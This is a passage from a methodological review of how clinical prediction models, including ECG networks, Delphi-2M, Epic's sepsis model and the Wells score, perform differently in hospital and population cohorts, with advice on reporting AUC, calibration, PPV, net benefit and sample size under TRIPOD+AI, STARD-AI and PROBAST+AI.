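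Several other differences could explain the extra disease. The Chinese women were patients of an obstetrics and gynaecology department, so lung disease was not an obvious reason for their visit. Du and colleagues acknowledge having no data on household fuel smoke or air pollution, either of which can damage the lungs of women who have never smoked. The surveys relied on what women said a doctor had told them, while the hospital cohort could also use clinical records. The same 650 women were the only Chinese cohort and the only hospital cohort, so the data can't separate the effect of the country from the effect of the setting.

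Some of the fall in AUC comes from recorded case mix. The linear predictor has a standard deviation of about 0.91 in the US survey and 0.79 in the hospital, calculated from the published coefficients and frequencies and ignoring correlations between predictors. Most of this difference is because smoking varied less in the hospital. By the rare-outcome formula, the difference in standard deviation would lower a correct model's AUC by about 0.03, out of a total fall of 0.08. The hospital AUC has a 95% confidence interval of 0.634 to 0.750, so chance could account for much of the rest.

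The model was also miscalibrated in England, where it predicted 39% too many cases. Both of those cohorts were community surveys, so moving between countries or surveys can evidently cause sizeable errors even without a move to a hospital. The advice to recalibrate the model before using it in a hospital is sound whatever the cause of the errors.

### Smaller errors among healthy volunteers

In *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models*, the ECG models that scored highest in UK Biobank predicted age and sex. Neither is a disease, so the result is weak evidence of how well such models would find disease in the general population.

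The score for age was the mean absolute error, the average number of years by which a prediction misses. This measure depends heavily on how much people's ages vary. Guessing the median age for everyone, without using the ECG, would give a fairly low error in a cohort where most people are about the same age. The third column below gives the estimated error from such guessing, assuming that ages follow a bell curve.

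| Cohort | Range of the middle half of ages | Error from guessing the median | Model's error | Reduction | AUC for sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston hospital | 26 years | 15.6 years | 7.8 years | 50% | 0.937 |
| Brazilian primary care | 25 years | 14.8 years | 8.0 years | 46% | 0.935 |
| German hospital patients | 23 years | 13.6 years | 7.7 years | 44% | 0.947 |
| Shanghai hospital | 21 years | 12.4 years | 7.4 years | 41% | 0.942 |
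| UK Biobank | 12 years | 7.1 years | 5.9 years | 17% | 0.977 |

The model had its smallest error in UK Biobank, but also its smallest improvement over guessing. According to the paper, the ages of UK Biobank participants cluster at about 64 to 66, where the model's error is smallest.

The same thing happened with body mass index (BMI). Pastika, Sau and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography derived body mass index*, trained a network to predict BMI from the Boston hospital's ECGs and applied it to UK Biobank without retraining. The mean error fell from 3.95 to 2.94 BMI units, an apparent improvement of a quarter, but the share of the variation in BMI that the model explained also fell, from 43% to 39%. The same predictions can produce both results because BMI varied less among the UK Biobank volunteers.

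For the main age and sex comparison, the researchers retrained the prediction head, the small network that turns ECG features into an answer, separately for each cohort. They used 10,000 ECGs for training and 2,000 more from the same cohort for testing. The results therefore measure how easy each cohort is for a model fitted to it and do not test transportability. The table above comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers trained the head only on Boston patients. The model still performed best on UK Biobank, so the retraining did not cause that cohort's lead.

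The AUC for sex is harder to explain by differences in prevalence. Men made up between 39% and 54% of each cohort, and the AUC doesn't depend on that share. Healthier hearts and cleaner recordings are plausible reasons for the AUC of 0.977 in UK Biobank, but the study could not test them separately.

A separate finding concerns pooled data. The researchers pretrained one network on 5.2 million ECGs from four cohorts in Boston, Nashville, Brazil and Shanghai. In this kind of pretraining, the network learns without labels to give similar outputs for two ECGs from one patient and different outputs for ECGs from different patients in the same batch. When they trained and tested the prediction head within a single cohort, the pooled network was the best of all. When they trained the head on Boston and tested it elsewhere, the results split sharply:

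| Tested on | In the pretraining pool? | AUC for sex, mixed batches | AUC for sex, one cohort per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian primary care | Yes | 0.600 | 0.935 |
| Shanghai hospital | Yes | 0.659 | 0.942 |
| German hospital patients | No | 0.937 | 0.947 |
| UK Biobank | No | 0.974 | 0.977 |

When batches mixed patients from different cohorts, the error in predicting age for the Brazilian patients was 24 years, far worse than guessing the median. The network probably learned to separate the cohorts because it could tell many patients apart by their recording equipment. The Brazilian ECGs formed two clusters that matched two types of recorder. Filling each batch from a single cohort restored performance because separating the cohorts no longer helped. The failure occurred only in cohorts that the network had seen in pretraining and hardly affected the two unfamiliar ones, although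 the paper describes it as poor generalisation to unfamiliar data.

They also found that pretraining on hospital patients gave slightly better features than pretraining on healthier people. The AUC for predicting sex was 0.942 for both American hospitals, compared with 0.934 for Brazil and 0.924 for Shanghai. They suggest this is because sicker patients have more varied ECGs. But illness may not be the reason, because the American cohorts also had more recordings per patient (5.6 and 8.7, compared with 2.6 and 3.7 in the other two).

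### One hospital's ECG models, three outcomes

AIRE is a family of networks that predict future events from a single ECG. Its developers trained it on the same Boston hospital's records and tested it on UK Biobank and a cohort of Brazilian civil servants. They report the C-index, the share of comparable pairs in which the person who had the event sooner had the higher predicted risk. The mortality results come from the original AIRE study, the high blood pressure results from Sau and colleagues, and the diabetes results from Pastika, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for the prediction of future type 2 diabetes mellitus*.

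| Outcome | Boston: events, C-index | UK Biobank: events, C-index | Brazil: events, C-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 18.4%, 0.78 | 1.2%, 0.64 | 4.4%, 0.71 |
| High blood pressure | 33.2%, 0.70 | 4.3%, 0.70 | – |
| Type 2 diabetes | 14.5%, 0.67 | 0.6%, 0.69 | 14.5%, 0.63 |

Event rates were much lower in UK Biobank than in Boston for all three outcomes. The C-index fell for death, stayed the same for high blood pressure and rose slightly for diabetes, though chance could explain the rise. Low event rates therefore can't generally explain a low C-index, and these results don't support a rule that hospital models do worse, or better, among volunteers.

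The review *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for predicting mortality and major adverse cardiovascular events* lists the UK Biobank figure for death as the lowest of AIRE's external results. Part of the gap between that figure and the Boston result probably comes from who was tested in Boston. For death, the developers pooled inpatients and outpatients, and combining such different groups tends to raise the C-index. For high blood pressure and diabetes, they tested the model only on Boston outpatients, who are more like UK Biobank's volunteers. Age also matters because it strongly predicts death and varied more in Boston, where its standard deviation was 18 years, than in UK Biobank, where it was 8. The developers had also adapted the original hospital model to Brazilian primary care patients before testing it on UK Biobank.

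The C-index for death also fell when models were tested in the other direction. *BenchECG and xECG* (Lunelli, Nicolson and colleagues, 2025) fitted several ECG models to Brazilian patients, 4.7% of whom died within five years, and tested the models on American patients, which the paper describes as an intensive care population, with a five-year mortality of 36%. Every model's C-index fell but stayed above 0.6.

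The steady C-index for high blood pressure is only limited evidence that the model works equally well in both cohorts. The model's score rises with age, so UK Biobank's narrower age range should have made participants harder to rank. Something else must have offset this effect, perhaps the fuller recording of diagnoses in UK Biobank, but the cause can't be determined from the published figures.

The diabetes percentages aren't directly comparable. The figure is 14.5% in both Boston and Brazil, but the Boston denominator includes people who already had diabetes, and the Brazilian participants were followed for nearly twice as long. Among people without diabetes at the start, there were roughly 3.0 new cases per 100 people per year in Boston, 1.4 in Brazil and 0.2 in UK Biobank. The Brazilian study measured participants' blood sugar, which finds cases that no doctor has diagnosed, while the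 Boston study relied on diagnostic codes. If undiagnosed cases are milder, including them could partly explain why the C-index was lower in Brazil.

Pastika and colleagues also call the diabetes model well calibrated in all three cohorts, citing Brier scores of 0.164 in Boston, 0.145 in UK Biobank and 0.119 in Brazil. A Brier score can't establish calibration by itself. Only 0.6% of UK Biobank participants developed diabetes, so assigning everyone the average risk would give a Brier score of about 0.006. Unless the 0.145 refers to another outcome or subset, the model's predicted risks for these volunteers were far too high.

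### Delphi-2M, from British volunteers to Danish registers

*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, which is built much like the language models behind chatbots but learns from sequences of diagnoses instead of words. The researchers trained it on data from 402,799 UK Biobank participants to predict the rates of more than 1,000 diseases, then applied it unchanged to 1.93 million Danes aged 50 to 80. The average AUC across diseases was 0.69 in a later period of UK Biobank and 0.67 in Denmark. They conclude that the model largely applies across national healthcare systems.

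For ranking people by risk, on average, the data support that conclusion. They don't show what caused the difference of 0.02, because the two tests differed in several ways:

| | UK Biobank test | Danish test |
|---|---|---|
| People | Volunteers still alive in July 2020, most of whom had supplied earlier records for training | Residents who had played no part in training |
| Sources of diagnoses | Hospitals, general practitioners, registries and self-report | A national hospital register |
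| Weight, smoking and alcohol | Available | Missing |
| Period predicted | July 2021 to July 2022 | 2017 |

Testing on people who were also in the training data may have inflated the British result, and the missing lifestyle data probably lowered the Danish one. Denmark's register includes ill people who would never volunteer for a study, so its population is more varied, which should have made it easier to rank people by risk. These effects could largely cancel out, so a small overall change is weak evidence that each effect was small.

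The change in AUC also varied between diseases. Across diseases, the AUCs had a standard deviation of 0.09 in each country and a correlation of 0.76 between countries. That implies a standard deviation of about 0.06 for the change in AUC, three times the average change. Some of this variation is chance, since the test included diseases with as few as 25 cases, but a doctor interested in one disease should look up the result for that disease.

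A reader can also pick the wrong baseline. Shmatko and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.76 for UK Biobank participants left out of training, but that figure is for predicting the next diagnosis, which is easier because it often follows closely from the one before. The British AUC of 0.69 and the Danish AUC of 0.67 were both measured with a one-year gap between the data and the prediction. Comparing 0.76 with 0.67 would suggest a loss more than four times as large as the like-for-like comparison of 0.69 with 0.67.

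Shmatko and colleagues found that the model had learned patterns that came from how UK Biobank's records were collected. UK Biobank lacks some sources for some participants, and a person with one hospital record is more likely to have others. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, the model predicted rates that were on average ten times as high for people who already had another hospital diagnosis as for people who did not. In the Danish data, every recorded diagnosis comes from the hospital register, so a previous hospital diagnosis no longer helps distinguish people whose hospital records are available from people whose records are missing. Losing this signal could explain part of the fall in AUC, and it could make the predicted rates of some diseases too high even where the model still ranks people well by risk.

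### Sepsis alerts in sicker and healthier hospitals

Hospitals also differ in how ill their patients are. In 2018, Epic, an American maker of electronic health records, released a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The research letter *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2023) compared the model's performance in nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other conditions in sicker patients.

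A higher incidence can't lower the AUC by itself, so differences in the kinds of patient are the right sort of explanation. But nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of three characteristics that tend to occur together. Results for this first version varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives external AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* gives a pooled AUC of 0.65, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

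Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis incidence | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
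| AUC per score, over the whole stay | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PPV at that score | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Median stay of patients without sepsis | 0.7 days | 1.0 days | 0.2 days | 0.2 days |
| Median number of scores per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |

The AUC per encounter was again higher where sepsis was rarer. PPV was higher at MetroHealth than in Michigan, although sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth. If the cohorts had differed only in incidence, PPV at MetroHealth would have been about 0.06 instead of 0.20.

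The bottom two rows suggest why. Half of the patients without sepsis at Emory and MetroHealth left within about five hours, so many were probably emergency visitors with minor problems, who are easy to tell from people with sepsis. The counting method adds to the difference, because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes and the analysis per encounter counts a patient as flagged if any score reaches the threshold. A patient with 93 scores therefore has many more chances of a false alarm than one with 11. When Wong and colleagues analysed each score separately, looking ahead to the end of the stay, Emory fell below Oregon, so the order of the hospitals depends partly on the unit of analysis.

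Each health system had also fine-tuned the revised model on its own past patients, so the four columns describe four versions of the model and can't show how any one version would perform in a different health system. Even after this tuning, the cut-off needed for the same sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37, so no health system could safely have used another's threshold.

Comparing models within a hospital avoids most of these problems because the models are tested on the same patients. Wong and colleagues ran the old model silently alongside the new one, and the new one did better at every site. However, the size of the improvement reflects both a better model and local tuning.

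### The Wells score in general practice

Among patients the Wells score classed as low risk for a blood clot in the leg, 3% had a clot in the hospital clinics where specialists developed the score, compared with 12% in primary care. Prevalence can't explain why the score did worse in primary care. Riley and colleagues attribute the increase to differences in how the two settings select and define patients with a suspected clot, which change the mix of predictor values.

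A difference in prevalence alone would multiply the odds of a clot by the same factor at every score. Among patients with a low-risk score, 3% had a clot in the hospital clinics and 12% in primary care, which is a 4.4-fold difference in odds. For prevalence to explain this difference, clots would have to be far more common among suspected cases in primary care. In the clot study by Debray and colleagues described earlier, they were if anything slightly less common there, at 13% to 22% in three primary care groups and 23% in a hospital group. If a fifth of suspected patients have a clot in both settings, a low-risk score divides the odds by about 8 in the hospital clinics but by less than 2 in primary care. The score must therefore be less informative among the general practitioners' patients.

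This is consistent with Riley and colleagues' explanation, but it could also arise because general practitioners judge one item in the score differently from specialists who see clots every week. That item is the doctor's own opinion of whether another diagnosis is at least as likely. We can't tell from the two percentages alone which explanation is right.

Riley and colleagues also report how much model performance varies between settings. A different model for leg clots, tested in 12 studies with 10,014 patients, predicted almost exactly the right number of clots on average, but the plausible range for the observed-to-expected ratio in a new setting was about 0.4 to 2.6. QRISK2, the cardiovascular model, had an average AUC of 0.83 across 364 general practices, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 0.88 for a new practice. General practices alone can differ by 0.12, so the gap of 0.07 between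 one survey and one hospital in the lung-disease study doesn't show that the hospital setting caused the difference.

### Sorting the cases

The table sorts the comparisons by how the headline score makes the model look in the second setting or, for sepsis, in the hospitals with healthier patients.

| Headline result | Comparison | Reading that the data best support |
|---|---|---|
| Looked better | Age and BMI from ECGs, in UK Biobank | The errors shrank because the volunteers varied less |
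| Looked better | Sex from ECGs, in UK Biobank | The ranking was better, for unknown reasons |
| Looked better | Revised sepsis model, where sepsis was rarer | Short, simple visits are easier to classify and give fewer chances of a false alarm |
| Looked worse | Lung-disease model, in a Chinese hospital | Predicted risks were much too low, and country and setting can't be separated |
| Looked worse | AIRE for death, in UK Biobank | Inpatients and a wide age range probably raised the Boston score |
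| Looked worse | Wells score, in primary care | The score was less informative, and prevalence was not the cause |
| Cannot tell | AIRE for high blood pressure and diabetes, in UK Biobank | Ranking was about the same, while outcome recording and follow-up differed |
| Cannot tell | Delphi-2M, in Denmark | The fall was small, and differences between the tests could have hidden or caused it |

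## Reporting performance so that settings can be compared

Readers would have less to work out if papers reported a few more numbers, such as the prevalences missing from Lin and colleagues' review of ECG models. Researchers usually have these numbers, and most would fit in one table.

### What to report for each cohort

A validation report should start with the setting where doctors would use the model, because readers need it to judge the rest of the report. Riley and colleagues advise that the validation data should represent that setting and its population. They note that testing a model in UK Biobank leaves its performance uncertain in people under 40 or over 69.

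| Item | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Intended setting and use | Shows whether a claim about screening depends on hospital patients |
| Recruitment flow, with numbers at each step | Reveals selection, and who missed the confirming test |
| Cases, total and dates | Gives the prevalence and the precision of the sensitivity |
| Predictors and linear predictor, for cases and non-cases separately | Distinguishes a prevalence shift from other differences in case mix |
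| Severity among cases, other illnesses among non-cases | Helps to explain changes in sensitivity and specificity |
| AUC with its case-mix benchmark | Shows how much of a change the recorded case mix explains |
| Calibration plot and observed-to-expected ratio | Shows whether the probabilities are right |
| Sensitivity and specificity at a prespecified threshold | Describes the model as a clinic would use it |
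| PPV at the study's prevalence and at the intended one | Shows how many alarms would be false in practice |
| Net benefit, compared with flagging everyone and no one | Shows whether using the model does more good than harm |

Researchers should fix the threshold before they see the outcomes. If they choose the threshold that performs best on the test data, the result partly reflects chance patterns that won't recur in a clinic.

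Riley and colleagues recommend that the calibration plot include a smoothed curve with a confidence interval, and note that many researchers publish no calibration plot. Leaving it out can hide poor calibration, as Van Calster and colleagues show with EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. In British and Irish data from 2001 to 2011, its AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. But at the start of the period it predicted a death rate of 5.6% when the actual rate was 4.1%, and by the end it predicted 7.6% when the actual rate was 2.8%.

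A study of several sites should report the spread of results as well as the average. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that predicts death from COVID-19, which researchers tested in 24 cohorts. The pooled ratio of observed to expected deaths was 0.65, but the plausible range for a new cohort was 0.23 to 1.89. The model could therefore predict about four times the true number of deaths in one hospital and only about half the true number in another.

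### A specimen table

Suppose researchers test the running model on 1,000 hospital patients and 10,000 people from the general population. The cohorts differ only in prevalence. The model flags anyone whose predicted risk is above 36%, a threshold set beforehand in the hospital. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals unless marked as standard deviations (SD).

| | Hospital | Population |
|---|---|---|
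| Cases / people | 300 / 1,000 (30%) | 100 / 10,000 (1%) |
| Mean linear predictor, everyone | −1.9 (SD 3.4) | −3.5 (SD 2.4) |
| Mean linear predictor, cases | 1.8 (SD 2.3) | 1.8 (SD 2.3) |
| Mean linear predictor, non-cases | −3.5 (SD 2.3) | −3.5 (SD 2.3) |
| AUC | 0.95 (0.94 to 0.96) | 0.95 (0.93 to 0.97) |
| Benchmark AUC, after correcting for prevalence | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio, hospital probabilities kept | 1.00 (0.91 to 1.10) | 0.08 (0.07 to 0.10) |
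| True positives / false positives | 255 / 70 | 85 / 990 |
| Sensitivity | 0.85 (0.81 to 0.89) | 0.85 (0.77 to 0.91) |
| Specificity | 0.90 (0.88 to 0.92) | 0.90 (0.89 to 0.91) |
| PPV in this cohort | 0.78 (0.74 to 0.83) | 0.08 (0.06 to 0.10) |
| PPV at a prevalence of 1% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Net benefit at the hospital's cut-off (false positives weighted 1/9) | 0.247 | −0.0025 |
| Net benefit of flagging everyone | 0.222 | −0.10 |
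| Net benefit, flagging at a corrected risk of 10% | 0.266 | 0.004 |

A fair summary of this table would be that the model found 85% of cases in each group, but that in the population 12 of every 13 alarms were false and the predicted risks, before correction, were about twelve times too high on average. It would be misleading to say that the model generalised well because its accuracy rose from 88.5% to 90.0% in the general population, or that it failed to generalise because its PPV fell from 78% to 8%, even though these figures are correct.

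A calibration plot would clearly show the error in the probabilities. Among people in the population with a predicted risk of 40%, only about 1.5% would have the disease.

The rows for the linear predictor show why it helps to separate cases from non-cases. Among cases, the scores have the same mean and spread in both cohorts, and the same is true among non-cases. The overall standard deviation is 3.4 in the hospital and 2.4 in the population only because a larger proportion of the hospital patients are cases. Without the separate figures, this difference could suggest that people in the population are more alike and harder to rank. Riley and colleagues recommend a histogram of the predictions with a mean and standard deviation, and show it separately for people with and without the outcome.

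### How many cases a study needs

The precision of a sensitivity depends on the number of cases, however many healthy people the cohort contains:

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √[sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / number of cases]

A cohort of 5,000 people has only 50 cases at a prevalence of 1%. The table shows how the margin changes with prevalence.

| Prevalence | Cases among 5,000 people | Margin around a sensitivity of 0.85 | Margin around a specificity of 0.90 | People needed for a margin of 0.05 around the sensitivity |
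|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,500 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 650 |
| 10% | 500 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 50 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 20,000 |
| 0.1% | 5 | Too few cases for this formula | 0.01 | 200,000 |

If a study includes five cases and the model finds four, its estimated sensitivity is 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.28 to 0.99. Population studies can therefore estimate specificity very precisely while their estimates of sensitivity remain highly uncertain.

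Calibration often needs more cases than the AUC does. A common rule of thumb is to have at least 100 cases and 100 non-cases, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, argue that no single number works for every model, because precision also depends on prevalence and on the spread of the linear predictor. They propose working out the sample size by simulation:

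1. Specify the expected distribution of the linear predictor in the new cohort, and how well calibrated the model is likely to be.
2. Choose the widest acceptable confidence interval for each measure.
3. Pick a starting sample size and draw a linear predictor for each imaginary person.
4. Convert it to a risk, and use that risk to draw whether the person has the disease.
5. Calculate the measures and their confidence intervals.
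6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 about 500 times and average the widths of the intervals.
7. Change the sample size until every average width meets its target.

They apply this to the thrombosis model by Debray and colleagues, with 22% prevalence and a linear predictor with a standard deviation of 1.47.

| | Interval width with 100 cases | Interval width with 200 cases | Target width | People (cases) needed |
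|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 385 (85) |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.2, on the log scale | 1,379 (302) |
| Calibration slope | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 2,430 (531) |

Thus, 100 cases could be enough to measure this model's AUC fairly well but too few to distinguish a calibration slope of 0.8 from one of 1.2. For a population with 13% prevalence and a slightly wider spread of scores, the required sample rises to 3,156 people, but the number of cases in it falls to about 400.

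Snell and colleagues also describe the interval for net benefit as narrow with 100 cases. At a threshold of 10%, the model's net benefit was 0.153 and the interval was 0.08 wide. But flagging everyone would give a net benefit of about 0.13, which is inside that interval. A study meant to show that the model is better than flagging everyone should plan for a precise estimate of the difference in their net benefit.

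The simulation's accuracy depends on its inputs. In the specimen table, the linear predictor has a standard deviation of 3.4 in the hospital and 2.4 in the population, so a researcher who planned the population study with the hospital's figure would get the wrong sample size. Snell and colleagues suggest a pilot study when the new population is likely to differ. They also warn that the method sets the average interval width, so some studies of the recommended size will have wider intervals. When a dataset already exists, as with UK Biobank, researchers can use the same simulation before they start to estimate how precise their results will be.

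### What the guidelines require

Two reporting guidelines cover most of these studies. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) replaces a 2015 version and lists 27 items for any study that develops or tests a prediction model, whether a regression or a neural network. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) sets out minimum criteria for studies of AI diagnosis. The item numbers below come from *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*.

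Reviewers who want to judge a study rather than describe it can use *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025). It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they tested it. The last column lists questions from the testing part.

| Topic | TRIPOD+AI | STARD-AI | PROBAST+AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | 3b | 3, 34 | Applicability ratings |
| Setting and how people entered | 6a, 6b | 8, 9, 10 | 1.3 |
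| Flow of participants | 20a | 24 | No separate question |
| Differences from the development data | 16, 20c | 29 | No separate question |
| Whether the data match the intended population | 5a | 28 | 1.3 |
| Severity in cases, other diagnoses in non-cases | No separate item | 26a, 26b | No separate question |
| Choice of threshold | 15, for development studies only | 15c | No separate question |
| Sample size | 10 | 22 | 4.2 |
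| Artificially balanced data | 13 | No separate item | 4.4 |
| Performance | 12e, 23a | 30, 31 | 4.7 |

TRIPOD+AI covers most of what readers need to compare cohorts. Item 6a requires authors to state whether the setting was primary care, secondary care or the general population. Item 20a requires the number of people with and without the outcome, which gives the prevalence, and item 20c requires authors to compare important predictors and the outcome with the development data. But the checklist has no separate item for case severity, and its item on thresholds does not apply to studies that only test an existing model.

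STARD-AI fills both gaps. Items 26a and 26b cover the severity of disease in cases and the alternative diagnoses in non-cases, and item 15c requires authors to distinguish prespecified cut-offs from exploratory ones. An author testing a diagnostic model in a new setting would benefit from following both checklists.

None of the three documents has a separate item for PPV recalculated at the intended prevalence. STARD-AI's item 28 comes closest. It covers whether the disease is distributed in the data as expected in the intended population, but an author could answer yes or no without reporting the PPV that a clinic would see.

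PROBAST+AI separates risk of bias from applicability, which people often confuse. Risk of bias concerns whether a study's estimates are systematically wrong for its target population, while applicability concerns whether its patients, predictors and outcome match the reader's intended use. A careful hospital study could have a low risk of bias for hospital patients but still raise serious applicability concerns for someone planning to screen the public. Moons and colleagues also distinguish bias from imprecision. A population study with 50 cases may give unbiased but imprecise estimates. Pooling data from many clinics can make an estimate very precise, but it may still be wrong for every clinic included.

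Question 4.4 is whether researchers who balanced their data artificially, for instance by duplicating cases, tested the model on data without that correction. If they didn't, the reported PPV applies to the prevalence created by the balancing.

*QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, February 2026) is the latest tool in the QUADAS series for reviews of diagnostic tests. Reviewers first define the ideal accuracy trial for their question, then compare each result with it. They rate each estimate of accuracy separately, whereas QUADAS-2 gave one rating to the whole study. This suits a paper that reports both a hospital and a population cohort, because one estimate may be relevant to screening when the other is not.

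*Diagnostic Accuracy of VE1 Immunohistochemistry for BRAF p.V600E in Colorectal Carcinoma*, an early application, reviews a tissue stain that detects a mutation in bowel cancer. Its reviewers rated 20 of 28 estimates at high risk of bias from the choice of participants, partly because some studies had enriched their cohorts with tumours of a particular genotype.

### How well papers comply

Compliance has long been poor. Murad and colleagues found that only 14 of 92 reviews of test accuracy discussed spectrum effects. Collins and colleagues cite many reviews in which studies of prediction models left out key details, and Moons and colleagues reach the same conclusion about AI models. Most of this evidence comes from papers that predate the new guidelines, so it can't show whether they have helped. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2026) offers a system for scoring how completely papers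 in different fields report their models.

A completely reported study can still be a poor one. Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI is not a tool for judging quality, and an author could follow every item while describing a badly chosen cohort. Van Calster and colleagues criticise journals that require every new model to have an external validation, because authors may then report whichever single setting gave a favourable result.

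Regulators could enforce higher standards than journals do. Moons and colleagues describe the use of prediction models as largely unregulated. They propose that regulators use PROBAST+AI when reviewing medical software, and name the US Food and Drug Administration among the organisations that could benefit. One aim is to align the intended use in a published study with the purpose the manufacturer declares to the regulator. This would reveal when a company had tested a program on hospital patients but sought approval for screening, though the proposal is not legally binding.

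### Which measures to recommend

TRIPOD+AI lets authors choose which performance measures to report, provided they explain their choice. The 2025 guidance led by Van Calster recommends the AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve (a graph of net benefit across thresholds), and a plot of predicted risks for people with and without the outcome.

Flores and colleagues object that separate measures are hard to weigh against each other, because a better AUC and better calibration are advantages in different units. Their example is APACHE IV, a score that predicts death among intensive care patients. In a public American dataset, its AUC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for white patients, but its predictions for African American patients were badly miscalibrated. Expressing both effects as average accuracy let them compare the sizes. The dataset included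 too few deaths among African American patients to support a general conclusion about the score.

Their solution is to average net benefit over a range of plausible prevalences, from a to b, at a fixed ratio of harms:

average score = 1 / [logit(b) − logit(a)] × ∫ net benefit d(logit prevalence)

Averaging on the logit (log-odds) scale gives about as much weight to prevalences between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 as to those between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. At each prevalence, the calculation corrects the model's probabilities before it applies the threshold. Flores and colleagues use a version of net benefit that credits true negatives, but for a given range and ratio of harms, this version ranks models in the same order as the usual one.

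The average net benefit depends heavily on the range of prevalences it covers. For the running model, with a threshold of 10% and prevalences from 1% to 30%, the average is about 0.073. The net benefit is 0.004 at 1% prevalence and 0.266 at 30%, so the average is far from the value in either the population or the hospital. Nearly nine-tenths of the average comes from prevalences above about 6%. A developer who used it to choose between two models could pick the one that is better in hospitals but worse for screening.

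Flores and colleagues intend the range to reflect uncertainty about where a model will be used, and they accept that averaging over a few known settings is simpler when only those settings matter. The score would suit a developer choosing one model for many screening clinics where prevalence is between 0.5% and 2%. But it assumes that only prevalence varies. To compare a hospital cohort with a population cohort, it is better to report the measures in Van Calster's guidance separately for each.
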